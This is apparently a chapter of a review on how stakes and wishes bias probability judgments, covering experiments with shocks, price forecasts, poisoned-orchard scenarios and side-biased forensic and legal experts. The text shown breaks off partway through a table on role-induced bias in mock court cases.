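In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were in each answer, from 50% to 100%. Under the payment rule, they did best by stating their true confidence. A computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was no higher than a participant's stated confidence, she won a prize if her answer was correct. If the number was higher, it became her percentage chance of winning the prize. Suppose she was 60% sure but claimed to be 80% sure, and the computer drew 70. She would have a 60% chance of winning, whereas an honest statement would have given her a 70% chance.

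Engelmann and colleagues found that the threat affected these confidence ratings about as much as it affected the answers. On average, participants put the probability that they had seen a dangerous patch at 48.6%, although half the patches were dangerous. This implies that they gave the correct answer a probability about 2.9 percentage points lower for dangerous patches than for harmless ones.

These ratings are some of the better evidence that a stake can change a stated probability. The experimenters controlled the stake, and participants had a reason to be honest and were given no number to copy. Hopeful guessing can't fully explain the result either, because someone who had no idea, guessed "harmless" and stated 50% confidence would not have contributed to the shift.

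But participants rated their confidence only after answering, and the scale didn't go below 50%. Someone who answered "harmless" out of hope, while thinking the patch was 55% likely to be dangerous, could not report 45% confidence in that answer. Such answers may account for some of the 2.9 points. The later experiments omitted the ratings to keep the instructions short, so the evidence about probabilities comes mainly from these 60 people.

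People also differed considerably, with most leaning towards the harmless pattern but some towards the threatening one. In the online experiments, a person's gap in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their gap in the other half, so these differences were not just chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) reported suggestive evidence that people with a larger gap were more likely to believe in an afterlife, but found no relation between the gap and worry about climate change.

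### A model in which people choose what to believe

Engelmann and colleagues used a mathematical model to predict when people would deceive themselves in this task. In the model, a comforting belief reduces a person's dread of the shock but costs her money when it is wrong, and deceiving herself takes mental effort.

Suppose that a right tilt is dangerous and the patch tilts right. The participant's honest first impression is that it tilts right with probability p, but she may adopt a different belief, b. The accuracy prize is M. Under a simplified version of the payment rule, her expected winnings are

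½(1 + 2pb − b²)M.

This equals an amount that doesn't depend on b, minus ½M(p − b)². Her winnings are highest when b equals p, and an error of ten points costs her four times as much as an error of five.

Her dread of the shock is σqZb, where Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance of a shock if the patch is dangerous, and σ is how much she suffers from expecting it. Lowering b reduces her dread but not the chance of the shock.

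In the model, self-deception lowers utility by λ(p − b)². The model assumes that λ is larger when the patch is easier to read, because a clear impression is harder to deny.

She chooses the b that gives her the best balance of money, comfort and mental effort. Each small reduction in b reduces her dread at the rate σqZ, and increases her other costs at the rate (M + 2λ)(p − b). She should stop when the two rates are equal, which gives

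p − b = σqZ / (M + 2λ).

If a left tilt is dangerous instead, she raises her belief in a right tilt by the same amount. The total difference between the two situations, W, is therefore twice as large:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

For example, suppose a shock is as bad as losing €3, σ is 0.2, λ is 1.5, q is one third and the prize is €1. Then W is 0.4/4, or ten percentage points. Someone whose honest impression is 70% would believe 65% if a right tilt is dangerous and 75% if a left tilt is. The next table shows the model's prediction when one of these values changes, and the result of the closest experimental test.

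| Change | Predicted W, starting from 10 points | Experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer evidence (λ doubles to 3) | 5.7 points | Smaller gap for clearer patterns in all four experiments |
| Worse outcome (Z doubles to €6) | 20 points | A loss 50 times as large widened the gap by about 2.7 points, which was not significant |
| Larger prize (M rises from €1 to €20) | 1.7 points | The same increase narrowed the gap by about 1.4 points, which was not significant |

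The model correctly predicts the effect of ambiguity, but that prediction follows directly from the assumption that clear evidence is harder to distort. The prize result is only weak evidence against the model, because even a much larger prize will hardly change W if λ is very large compared with M.

The size of the loss is a bigger problem, because W is proportional to Z whatever the other values are. Losing £5 may not feel fifty times as bad as losing 10p, and participants' reported anxiety rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. But if losing £5 felt even twice as bad, the gap should have doubled.

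Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a revised model in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a certain point but not beyond it, and that point depends on how clear the evidence is. A person with something to fear deceives herself as much as the evidence allows, whether she could lose 10p or £5. The model fits the results, but the researchers devised it after seeing them.

If the revised model is correct, a trivial stake can bias people as much as a serious one when the evidence is equally vague. Earlier results give this some support, since committed football fans and people who had just been randomly assigned a runner showed almost the same bias in their predictions.

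### When accuracy payments reduce the bias

In the first three experiments, multiplying the payment for a correct answer by between 20 and 200 did not significantly reduce the gap. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10p and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Higher payments did make participants take longer to answer, but the patch had already disappeared, and the extra time didn't make them more accurate.

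The £8 was also a smaller incentive than it seems, because it depended on one trial chosen at random from as many as 48. A correct answer in any one trial was worth about 17p on average, so choosing an answer with a 40% chance of being right instead of one with a 60% chance would cost about 3p. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that the bias on threatening patterns cost participants about 87p in all, or roughly ten minutes' earnings on the survey website.

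In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots, so they could improve their accuracy by making the effort to count. Afterwards, 9% said they had always counted, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and a larger payment did not reduce their bias.

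The larger payment significantly reduced the bias only among people who sometimes counted. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that money reduces the bias when it leads people to gather better evidence, which makes self-deception harder. It doesn't seem to make people weigh the downsides of a comforting belief once they have formed an impression.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The larger payment did not significantly reduce the bias across all participants. The researchers also didn't assign people to count the dots or not. People who count may be more careful in general, and only 36 people said they always did. A better test would randomly allow some people to count and prevent others, while varying the payment in both groups.

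The explanation does help make sense of earlier findings, because the football fans whom Simmons and Massey offered $50 could probably learn little more about who would win by thinking harder. The results also make it less likely that the $20 accuracy prize hid a real bias in Bar-Hillel and Budescu's Dow Jones experiment, unless the prize led participants to consider the evidence more carefully.

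### Losing money and gaining it

The first four experiments involved only threats. In the fifth, Engelmann and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to two versions of the patch task with the same overall payoffs. Participants in the loss version started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a particular tilt appeared, while those in the gain version received 50p whenever it appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8 after 32 trials, plus a possible £1 for accuracy.

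Participants in the loss version were about 14 points less accurate on the tilt that cost them money. In the gain version, participants were about five points less accurate on the tilt that earned them money, whereas wishful thinking would have made them more accurate on it. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants in the loss version reported more anxiety and less excitement, which Engelmann and colleagues take as evidence that negative emotions drive the bias. This is suggestive, but describing the money as a loss may also have changed things other than emotions, such as which tilt participants were watching for.

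The reversal in the gain version may come from hedging. Reporting the tilt that earns nothing gives a participant a little insurance, because she can win the accuracy payment when she misses out on the 50p. The reversal was small and not significant among self-described risk-takers, who should care less about insurance. Participants could also hedge in the loss version, but Engelmann and colleagues think the opportunity was less obvious there.

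Hedging could therefore explain why people seemed pessimistic about gains, but this doesn't show that their actual beliefs were optimistic. Even the risk-takers showed no clear sign of wishful thinking about gains.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory results were mixed because the experiments dealt almost exclusively with gains. This focus on gains is more typical of the recent economic experiments than of the older psychological ones. In the marked-card experiments, participants could lose money as well as win it, and in the 2010 card experiment by Windschitl and colleagues, possible gains shifted predictions more than possible losses did. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's experiments with grids and bead jars also involved losses, but people's probability estimates did not become more hopeful.

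Losses therefore don't always have a stronger effect than gains, and sometimes they have no effect. In studies of the severity effect, people judge a harmful event more likely when its consequences are worse, the opposite of what happened with the shocks. The strong effect of losses may depend on conditions these experiments shared, such as a vague visual impression and an immediate threat.

### Price forecasts and lotteries

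Mayraz's experiment with wheat prices, by contrast, did find wishful thinking about gains. Among its 145 students, those who earned more from high prices forecast prices £452 higher on average than those who earned more from low ones. The difference was less than 4% of the possible price range of £4,000 to £16,000. It falls to £390 if the analysis includes 13 students who were left out because they admitted to deliberately shading their forecasts.

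The experiment also tested whether people balance comfort against the cost of being wrong. If they do, and nothing else restrains them, raising the accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 should reduce the bias to a fifth of its size. The measured bias was £298 with a £1 bonus, about £560 with a £2 bonus and £645 with a £5 bonus. The increase may be due to chance, but the results are incompatible with the predicted reduction (p = .014).

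Mayraz explained this with a different model, in which wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely, without the person choosing to believe it. When there are two possible outcomes, the model adds a constant multiple of the difference in payoff to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, if an event would earn someone £4 and each pound adds 0.1 to her log-odds, her estimate would rise from 50% to about 60%, or from 5% to about 7%. Accuracy payments don't appear in the model, so they make no difference unless they lead people to better information.

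This model fits the failure of accuracy payments in both sets of experiments. But it implies that a larger stake produces a larger bias, which Engelmann and colleagues did not find for losses. Mayraz halved the stake for 26 students and found a bias of £260, compared with £495 for the others. The group was too small to show whether the stake caused the difference.

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022, *Farmers and Bakers*) ran a modified version of Mayraz's experiment online with 181 people and found the reverse. People who earned more from high prices predicted prices $427 lower than people who earned more from low ones. Hedging could also explain this, since participants earned $10 if their forecast was within $50 of the correct price. Only the more risk-tolerant people who gained from high prices were too optimistic, which fits this explanation.

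The replication gives reason to doubt that Mayraz's result holds generally, but the size of the reversal is uncertain. The main statistical analysis lists standard errors of zero, which can't be right for forecasts that vary from person to person. The two experiments also used different charts and paid for accuracy in different ways.

Huseynov and colleagues asked cattle producers, acting as either buyers or sellers, to predict the market prices of bulls after watching videos of them. Producers who saw only the videos were optimistic, but those who also received breeding data were not. This result, from people with experience of the market, fits the finding that clearer evidence reduces the bias.

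In *Testing models of belief bias*, Coutts (2019) varied both the money people could win if an event occurred and the payment for judging its probability accurately. Participants were too optimistic overall, although Engelmann and colleagues report that the wishful thinking appeared in only one of three tasks. A larger accuracy payment made participants more optimistic.

The payment rule itself could have this effect. Coutts used a rule like the one in the shock experiment. Suppose the computer's random number can be anything from 0 to 100. A participant who believes an event is 90% likely can expect to win the accuracy prize about 90% of the time, whereas one who believes it is 50% likely can expect to win about 63% of the time. Believing that the event is likely therefore makes the prize seem more likely, and a larger prize makes this belief more attractive. In an earlier version of the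 paper, Coutts (2015) concluded that the mental burden of distorting reality, rather than the financial cost of being wrong, limits optimism.

### Updating on good and bad news

Wishes could also affect how people revise their beliefs. Barron tested this in an experiment published in 2021, with 222 people in London and Berlin. Participants judged which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One urn contained five blue balls and three red ones, and the other three blue and five red. Participants knew the initial probability of each urn and gave a new estimate after each of five draws. Some would receive £10 if the balls came from one urn and 10p if they came from the other, while others would receive 10p either way.

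If both urns are equally likely at first, drawing a blue ball should raise the probability of the mostly blue urn from 50% to 62.5%. On average, participants revised their probabilities by close to the correct amount, and good news did not affect them significantly more than bad news, with or without a correction for hedging. The correction had a larger effect on the probabilities themselves. Participants with £10 at stake gave lower probabilities for the urn that would pay them when the payment table made the opportunity to hedge obvious than when it didn't. After Barron's correction, people with the same information gave similar probabilities whether or not they had £10 at stake.

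This careful study found no desirability bias in stated probabilities, but the participants knew the initial odds and exactly how informative each ball was. As with marked cards, the task left them little room to interpret the evidence favourably. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that people are biased when the evidence is vague.

Psychologists dispute whether people favor good news when they judge their own risks. In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each misfortune was, and then asked again. People revised their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected. Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that people without any bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose a man believes that 30% of people get a disease, but that his family history multiplies his odds by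 four, which puts his risk at 63%. If he learns that the true average is 20%, his estimate should fall by 13 points, but if he learns that it is 40%, it should rise by less than 10 points. Garrett and Sharot defended the original finding in 2017, but Burton and colleagues later found the same asymmetry for neutral life events, which people neither hope for nor fear. As Engelmann and colleagues point out, the original studies also didn't experimentally vary what people had reason to hope for, so they are much weaker evidence of wishful thinking than the experiments with shocks and losses.

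## Severe outcomes and unwanted events that are judged more likely

The severity effect, in which worse harms seem more likely, is the opposite of the effect in the shock experiments. It is hard to study with real dangers because the worst ones are usually rare, and people overestimate rare events of all kinds. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, mentions that radiographers overrate the chance that a growth is a malignant tumour and that weather forecasters overrate the chance of severe weather, but these errors may arise only because the events are rare. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by inventing a danger and showing everyone the same odds.

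### An orchard and a falling bomb

In their first experiment, online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Some read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there. Others read that the yellow trees' fruit was only sour. For each of three grids, in which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half and more than 90% of the trees, everyone estimated the chance that the girl would get an apple from a yellow tree if she picked at random. They could see the grid while estimating, but it had too many cells to count.

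Participants gave higher probability estimates for poisonous apples than for sour ones. The effect appeared again in an exact replication and in a third experiment with new colours, new proportions and more closely matched stories. Harris's thesis also describes two experiments, omitted from the article, about a bomber that is short of fuel and has to drop its bomb in a river or on land. Participants thought the bomb about equally likely to hit land whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields.

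Harris suspected that the difference depended on whether anyone could still act. A farmer who knows the risk can keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody can prevent a bomb that has to fall. To test this, Harris and colleagues told one group that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which might hurt his daughter, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. They told another group that he had tried everything and could do nothing more. The apples were poisonous in both stories. In a final experiment, debris from air force training flights would fall on a town in some versions of the story and on a wasteland in others. The air force was either still choosing a site and asking for advice, or had nowhere else to train.

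The table gives the average gap between groups in percentage points, worked back from the test statistics.

| Experiment | People analysed | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 4.9 |
| Orchard, exact repetition | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | 2.6 |
| Orchard, new grids | Over 200 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 3 |
| Bomber | 61 | City or fields | Under 1 (not significant) |
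| Bomber, with a grid | 110 | City or fields | About 1 (not significant) |
| Orchard, poisonous apples only | 192 | Farmer can or can't act | 3.1 |
| Training flights | 205 | Town or wasteland | 2.5 |
| Training flights | 205 | Air force can or can't act | 2.5 |

In the orchard experiment, severity had a small but consistent effect on probability estimates. When fewer than 5% of the trees were yellow, people put the chance of a sour apple at about 13%, which was too high. Their estimates for poisonous apples were even higher, and therefore less accurate, so the effect did not come from people taking more care over a serious question.

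The evidence that control matters is less secure. The bomber experiments had margins of error of about five and three points, so they could easily have missed an effect of three points. In the experiment with training flights, severity should have raised estimates only when the air force could act, but its effect did not differ significantly between the situations where it could and could not. Harris relied instead on a test of whether the averages fitted the predicted pattern of one high group and three low ones. They did, but the test would have given the same result if severity and control had each raised estimates independently. The thesis reports a significant effect of severity when the air force could act, but the statistic printed for it is too small to be significant and doesn't fit the other figures, so it is probably a misprint.

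The fence experiment is the best evidence for the role of control, because the danger was equally severe in both groups. But only one group was advising a worried father, and someone who believes the chance is 50% might tell him 55% as a warning.

### When underestimating costs more

Harris and colleagues explain their results by the consequences of being wrong, as Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, had done for many kinds of judgment. If a doctor says there is a "slight chance" of skin cancer, a patient who takes the risk too lightly may skip the check-ups that would save her life, while one who takes it too seriously loses some time and is pleasantly surprised. Someone unsure of a probability therefore has a reason to choose a figure from the high end of what seems plausible.

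Suppose an engineer advises a town on the chance of a flood. She thinks it could be anything from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely. Each percentage point she underestimates the chance by will cost the town £3,000 in preventable damage, and each point she overestimates it by will cost £1,000 in needless precautions.

| Her estimate | Expected cost of being too low | Expected cost of being too high | Total |
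|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £7,500 | £2,500 | £10,000 |
| 55% | £1,875 | £5,625 | £7,500 |
| 60% | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

An estimate of 50% is as likely to be too low as too high, but being too low costs three times as much. She therefore gains by raising her estimate until the chance that it is still too low falls to one in four, which happens at 55%. Adding another point would then save £3,000 a quarter of the time and cost £1,000 three-quarters of the time, so she would gain nothing by going higher. If she could narrow the range to between 48% and 52%, her best estimate would be 51%. If the town could do nothing about a flood, neither error would cost anything and she would have no reason to raise her estimate above 50%.

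Harris describes raising an estimate to be safe as a rational response to uncertainty, but it is rational only if whoever acts on the estimate doesn't also account for the severity of the outcome. Suppose an engineer's best estimate of the chance of a flood is 5%, the flood would do £100,000 of damage and a barrier costs £6,000. The expected damage is £5,000, so the barrier is not worth buying. If she says 8% to be safe, the town calculates an expected damage of £8,000 and buys it. The town has then counted the flood's severity twice, because her estimate already included it.

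It is also unclear whether people distort what they believe or only what they report. Harris thinks that the belief itself changes, and cites a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999). Buyers and sellers of a used truck privately wrote down their guesses of the other side's limit, and the guesses were too favourable to themselves. When the real limits were revealed, some concluded that the other person was lying. Nobody else in the negotiation saw the guesses, so there was no reason to distort them for an audience. But a buyer also hopes that the seller will accept a low price, so ordinary wishful thinking would explain the same guesses.

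Studies of words such as "possible" and "unlikely" have the same difficulty. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people read a higher probability into such words when the outcome was worse, after allowing for how common it was. Harris notes that the effect was reliable in only one set of medical scenarios, and that this set included a decision about a flu vaccination with possibly fatal side effects, which fits the asymmetric-loss account. But patients may also know that doctors soften bad news, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed in 2006, and may take "possibly" to mean "probably" to correct for the doctor's tact.

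Park and colleagues observe that researchers often explain pessimistic estimates by simply assuming that one error is worse than another. Harris and colleagues did the same, since they did not ask participants how bad they thought each error would be. The account's prediction for welcome events depends on what counts as a loss. Weber argues that underestimating a good outcome also leads to a loss, because confidence can help to bring the outcome about, so estimates of good outcomes should rise too. Harris argues that these estimates should not rise, because missing a benefit is not a loss.

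Harris found no effect of good outcomes on probability estimates in four experiments. In one, a prize-winning employee picked a box that might contain either a £9,820 watch or a £9.99 paperweight. In two others, scientists searched part of a rainforest for plants that could cure either cancer or cold sores. In the last, participants themselves could win a chocolate bar. These results agree with the earlier grid experiments, which also found no wishful thinking. They don't settle the disagreement with Weber, because the employee and the scientists could not improve their chances, so confidence would not have helped them.

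### Arousal and vivid losses

Vosgerau proposed that people mistake their arousal, the excitement or tension of having a stake in an event, for a sign that the event is likely. If so, wanted and unwanted outcomes should both seem more probable than neutral ones. This explanation doesn't depend on how harmful errors would be.

On this account, the same person can seem optimistic or pessimistic depending on the question. A football supporter who thinks about her team winning may put the chance at 60%. If she thinks about it losing instead, she may put that chance at 50%, although the two can't add up to more than 100%. In 1966, Slovic had considered a similar idea, which he called the "It can happen to me" theory.

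Vosgerau ran four studies to test whether people with a stake in an event judge it more likely because they mistake their arousal for a sign of its likelihood. In the first, arousal raised people's likelihood judgments. The second traced the higher judgments of people with a stake to this mistake. The third found the same mistake for desirable and undesirable events, and the fourth found both optimism and pessimism among soccer fans.

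*Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis* (de Molière and Harris, 2016) reports that neither repetitions of Vosgerau's work nor new tests of the hypothesis supported it. The four experiments on good outcomes are also evidence against it, since a cure for cancer should be more exciting than a cure for cold sores, although reading about either may not excite people much. De Molière's doctoral thesis, *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, compared the arousal account with the asymmetric-loss account and favoured the latter. Harris helped to develop the asymmetric-loss account and to test the arousal account, so a comparison by researchers who did neither would be more convincing.

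Even if arousal is the wrong mechanism, Vosgerau's prediction points to a limit of many earlier experiments. Comparing people who will win money if an event happens with people who will lose money can't detect something that raises both groups' estimates. If people give a neutral event 50% and give both a gain and a loss 53%, the comparison shows no difference, so researchers also need a neutral group. Harris looked for such a pattern in Bar-Hillel and Budescu's grid data. In ten comparisons, people gave higher estimates for a large loss than for a small one five times and lower estimates three times, which is hardly more than chance would produce.

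In *Losses loom more likely than gains*, Bilgin (2012) compared losses directly with gains and reported, based on five experiments, that losses can seem more likely, which is the reverse of a desirability bias. Bilgin proposes that losses attract attention and people then imagine them, which makes them seem more probable. This is a version of the attention explanation for the World Cup results that adds the claim that bad outcomes draw more attention than good ones.

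Bilgin's finding also complicates the study of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who refuses an even bet to win or lose $100 may dislike losing $100 more than she would enjoy winning it, or she may feel that she is more likely to lose. We can't tell from her refusal alone which explanation is correct.

In Slovic's experiment with bags of chips, some people's estimates were biased towards the bags that would pay them and others' were biased away from them, but neither tendency was statistically significant. When Slovic paid for accuracy in a second experiment, some participants shifted their estimates towards the bags that would cost them money. Harris thinks they were deliberately hedging, in which case their stated probabilities are weak evidence of what they expected.

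### Bracing for bad news

People who brace for bad news lower their expectations because a disappointment hurts more when it comes as a surprise. Their reasoning resembles the engineer's, except that the harm from being too optimistic is emotional, so they have a reason to overestimate the risk even if nobody can do anything about it.

Taylor and Shepperd (1998) provide the clearest example among these studies. They led people to believe they were being tested for a medical condition with either severe or milder consequences. When the condition was severe, the usual optimism disappeared among people who expected to get their results soon. Severity made no difference among people who did not expect to get any results.

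People therefore seem to brace only when the outcome is serious and the news is about to arrive. This would explain why the bomber stories had no such effect, since no participant was waiting to hear where the bomb fell. Harris instead attributes the change in the medical study to a superstitious fear that an optimistic answer would bring bad luck. It is difficult to tell from a questionnaire whether someone has tried to give up hope, as in bracing, or still hopes but avoids saying so out of superstition.

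People do not always become pessimistic when they are about to learn a result that may be bad. Football fans stayed optimistic through a whole season, although they learned each result within days. In the shock experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, people leaned towards the answer that meant no shock, even though pain could follow within seconds.

### Why a threat sometimes lowers estimates

In the shock experiment, the threat lowered stated probabilities by about three points, roughly as much as severity raised them in the orchard experiment. The asymmetric-loss account partly explains this conflict, because participants' answers could not prevent the shock and so they had no reason to err on the side of caution. But the account predicts no shift in that situation, so something else must have made people optimistic.

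The most plausible explanation is the relief from dread in Engelmann and colleagues' model. The poisoned apples threatened only a fictional child, so participants had little dread to relieve. This explanation is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments used the same display with both real and imagined harm. The grid and bead-jar experiments also showed that the wish to avoid a real loss doesn't always make people optimistic.

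The experiments also differed in viewing time. The striped patch in the shock experiment vanished almost at once, while the trees stayed on the screen, and a brief glimpse may leave more room for self-deception. But viewing time can't be the whole explanation, because the threat also affected judgements of the coloured dots, which people had time to study and which are similar to trees in a grid.

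Engelmann and colleagues also asked a different kind of question. They first asked people which pattern they had seen, while Harris and colleagues asked for a percentage. Wishes shift yes-or-no predictions more than likelihood judgments, so this difference may explain some of the optimism. It can't easily explain all of it, because the threat also affected confidence ratings in the shock experiment, although people gave those ratings only after choosing an answer.

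Pruitt and Hoge's experiment with flashes of light suggests another reason for low estimates of losses. A flash from one of the lights could win or lose participants money, and they judged that flash more likely when it would pay more. Harris objects that they may have doubted that an experimenter would take their money, and so reasonably expected the profitable light. This objection is harder to make about the shock experiment, where participants could feel that the threat was real.

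Experimenters have directly varied only one of these differences, whether anyone could act, and only with imagined harm. A better test would threaten all participants with a real shock, show them the same dots, and use only some participants' estimates to decide whether they received protection. If both accounts are right, those participants should overestimate the danger, while participants who can do nothing about the shock should underestimate it.

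## Professionals and role-players given a side in legal, audit and financial judgments

Most people in the experiments so far had no training in what they were judging, and many had a stake in it only because an experimenter offered them money or threatened them with a loss. Lawyers, auditors and expert witnesses are trained for the judgments they make, and they usually have a stake because they work for one side. Experimenters can assign professionals to a side at random and measure how much this shifts their estimates.

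### Forensic experts working for the prosecution or the defence

When an American court decides whether a sex offender is still dangerous, each side can hire its own psychologist. The prosecution's experts tend to give the same offender higher risk scores than the defence's do. This could happen even if no expert were biased, because lawyers can choose experts known to score high or low.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues removed that possibility in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe the prosecution had hired them, and others to believe the defence had. The pay was $400 a day, according to *Adversarial allegiance* (2015).

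The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items worth up to two points each, and many of them concern character, such as whether the offender lacks remorse. The Static-99R has ten items, most of which an evaluator can take from the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of up to 0.85. At d = 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, if the scores are normally distributed. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports an average gap of about three points on the PCL-R, and gaps of more than six points in nearly a third of the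 pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert.

The side had less effect on Static-99R scores. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the difference to how much judgment each instrument requires. Two experts who count an offender's convictions should get the same number whichever side pays them. But an expert may be unsure whether an offender's lack of remorse deserves one point or two, and resolving three such doubts upwards instead of downwards adds three points to the total.

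This agrees with the earlier finding that people are more biased when the evidence is vague. So does a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Arter, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. They asked 100 experts on suggestible witnesses to review a police interview with a five-year-old, and varied which side had hired the experts and how suggestive the interview was. The summary's title indicates that the experts were more likely to favour their own side when the interview was flawed.

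Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard, the experts still didn't think they had a problem themselves.

### Belief, reporting and selective reading

An expert's estimate can favour her own side for several reasons. She may report an estimate she doesn't believe because it helps her client or will get her hired again. She may read the file with her client's case in mind, give too much weight to evidence that supports it, and honestly report the conclusion she reaches. Or she may weigh the evidence fairly but still think an outcome is more likely because she wants it. Bar-Hillel and Budescu looked for this last effect in their experiments with grids and jars and mostly failed to find it.

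Murrie's experiment measures the total effect of having a side and can't separate these causes. The experts presumably expected the lawyers to see their scores, so they had a reason to skew the scores toward their own side.

There is some evidence that experts also favour their side when they report a score. To convert a Static-99R score into a rate of reoffending, an evaluator chooses a group of past offenders for comparison. *Adversarial allegiance* notes that prosecution experts are far more likely to use a high-risk group, which makes the same score look worse. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, in which those who usually worked for the defence preferred practices that made the risk look as low as possible. But these evaluators had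 not been assigned to a side at random, and some may sincerely think that their comparison group is the right one.

Experimenters can test whether people believe their own estimates by asking for them privately and paying for accuracy, which removes the reason to misreport. To detect selective reading, they can instead vary whether people know their side when they read the evidence, make them think about the other side's case, or ask how much weight they give each piece of evidence.

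### Guessing what a judge awarded

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied when people learned their side in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. A judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant guessed the award, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), a guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned $1, and every $10,000 in the settlement moved $1 from the defendant to the plaintiff.

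*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses in this series of experiments were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Both sides had read the same pages and earned money for guessing correctly, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely to explain the difference.

In the 1995 experiment, some participants learned their role before they read the testimony. Others read it and guessed the award before learning which side they were on. The second group's guesses were expected to be unbiased, since participants had no side to favour yet. Pairs who learned their roles late were also more likely to settle, which suggests that they mostly kept the neutral estimates they had already formed.

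Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role before reading again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. They consider the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. A safer conclusion is that the direction of the effect is plausible and its size unknown. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect of knowing the role.

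Babcock and colleagues' 1997 experiment tested whether making people think about the other side's case would reduce their bias. It used the same lawsuit, with 98 business students who earned points towards their grades. Half had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

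The smaller gap has a standard error of $6,091, so it is compatible with no bias and also with a gap of more than $15,000. The list of weaknesses probably worked by making people consider evidence they had neglected, as Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. The instructions also told participants that the judge's ruling is often worse for a litigant than she expects, and a plaintiff could have lowered her guess for that reason alone. But in the researchers' earlier work, simply telling people about the bias made no difference. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think that they themselves were not.

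### Predicting a verdict after arguing for one side

The participants in the lawsuit experiments played litigants, who would gain or lose money themselves. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied people who argued on someone else's behalf. Over six semesters, 391 law students held short mock Supreme Court hearings of an insider-trading case in groups of three. One student represented the government, one the defendant, and one played a judge. After the argument, each student predicted who would win in the real Supreme Court.

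Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant and 40% of the judges. The odds ratio between the two sides was 4. In most semesters the students had received their roles only about 40 minutes earlier, but the gap was no smaller than in the semester when they had five days to prepare.

The students then rated their certainty from 50% to 100%, and the probabilities calculated from these ratings also differed by side. But the ratings have the same weakness as the confidence ratings in the shock experiment, because students gave them after choosing a winner and could not go below 50%.

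In the last two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that their role as advocates was over and that Spamann wanted their opinion as neutral observers. Among students who received their roles in class, the gap between the sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points without it. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, so a moderate effect can't be ruled out, but the reminder clearly didn't remove the bias.

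In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) had students in Bonn play interns for the prosecution or the defence in the case of Hans, an employee accused of stealing from his company's safe. The students read evidence for and against him and spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading for their side. They then predicted how a real German court had decided the same case, and were paid for accurate predictions. Separately, they estimated the probability that Hans was the thief.

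In the first experiment, a correct prediction earned €5. In the second, it earned €100 in one case out of ten. In the third, a plea negotiation, students could help their own side by predicting accurately.

| Experiment | Students | Predicted a conviction: prosecution / defence | Average probability of guilt: prosecution / defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 for a correct prediction | 149 | 64% / 50% | 66% / 50% |
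| One-in-ten chance of €100 | 92 | 56% / 40% | 65% / 55% |
| Plea negotiation | 29 | 46% / 37% | 65% / 49% |

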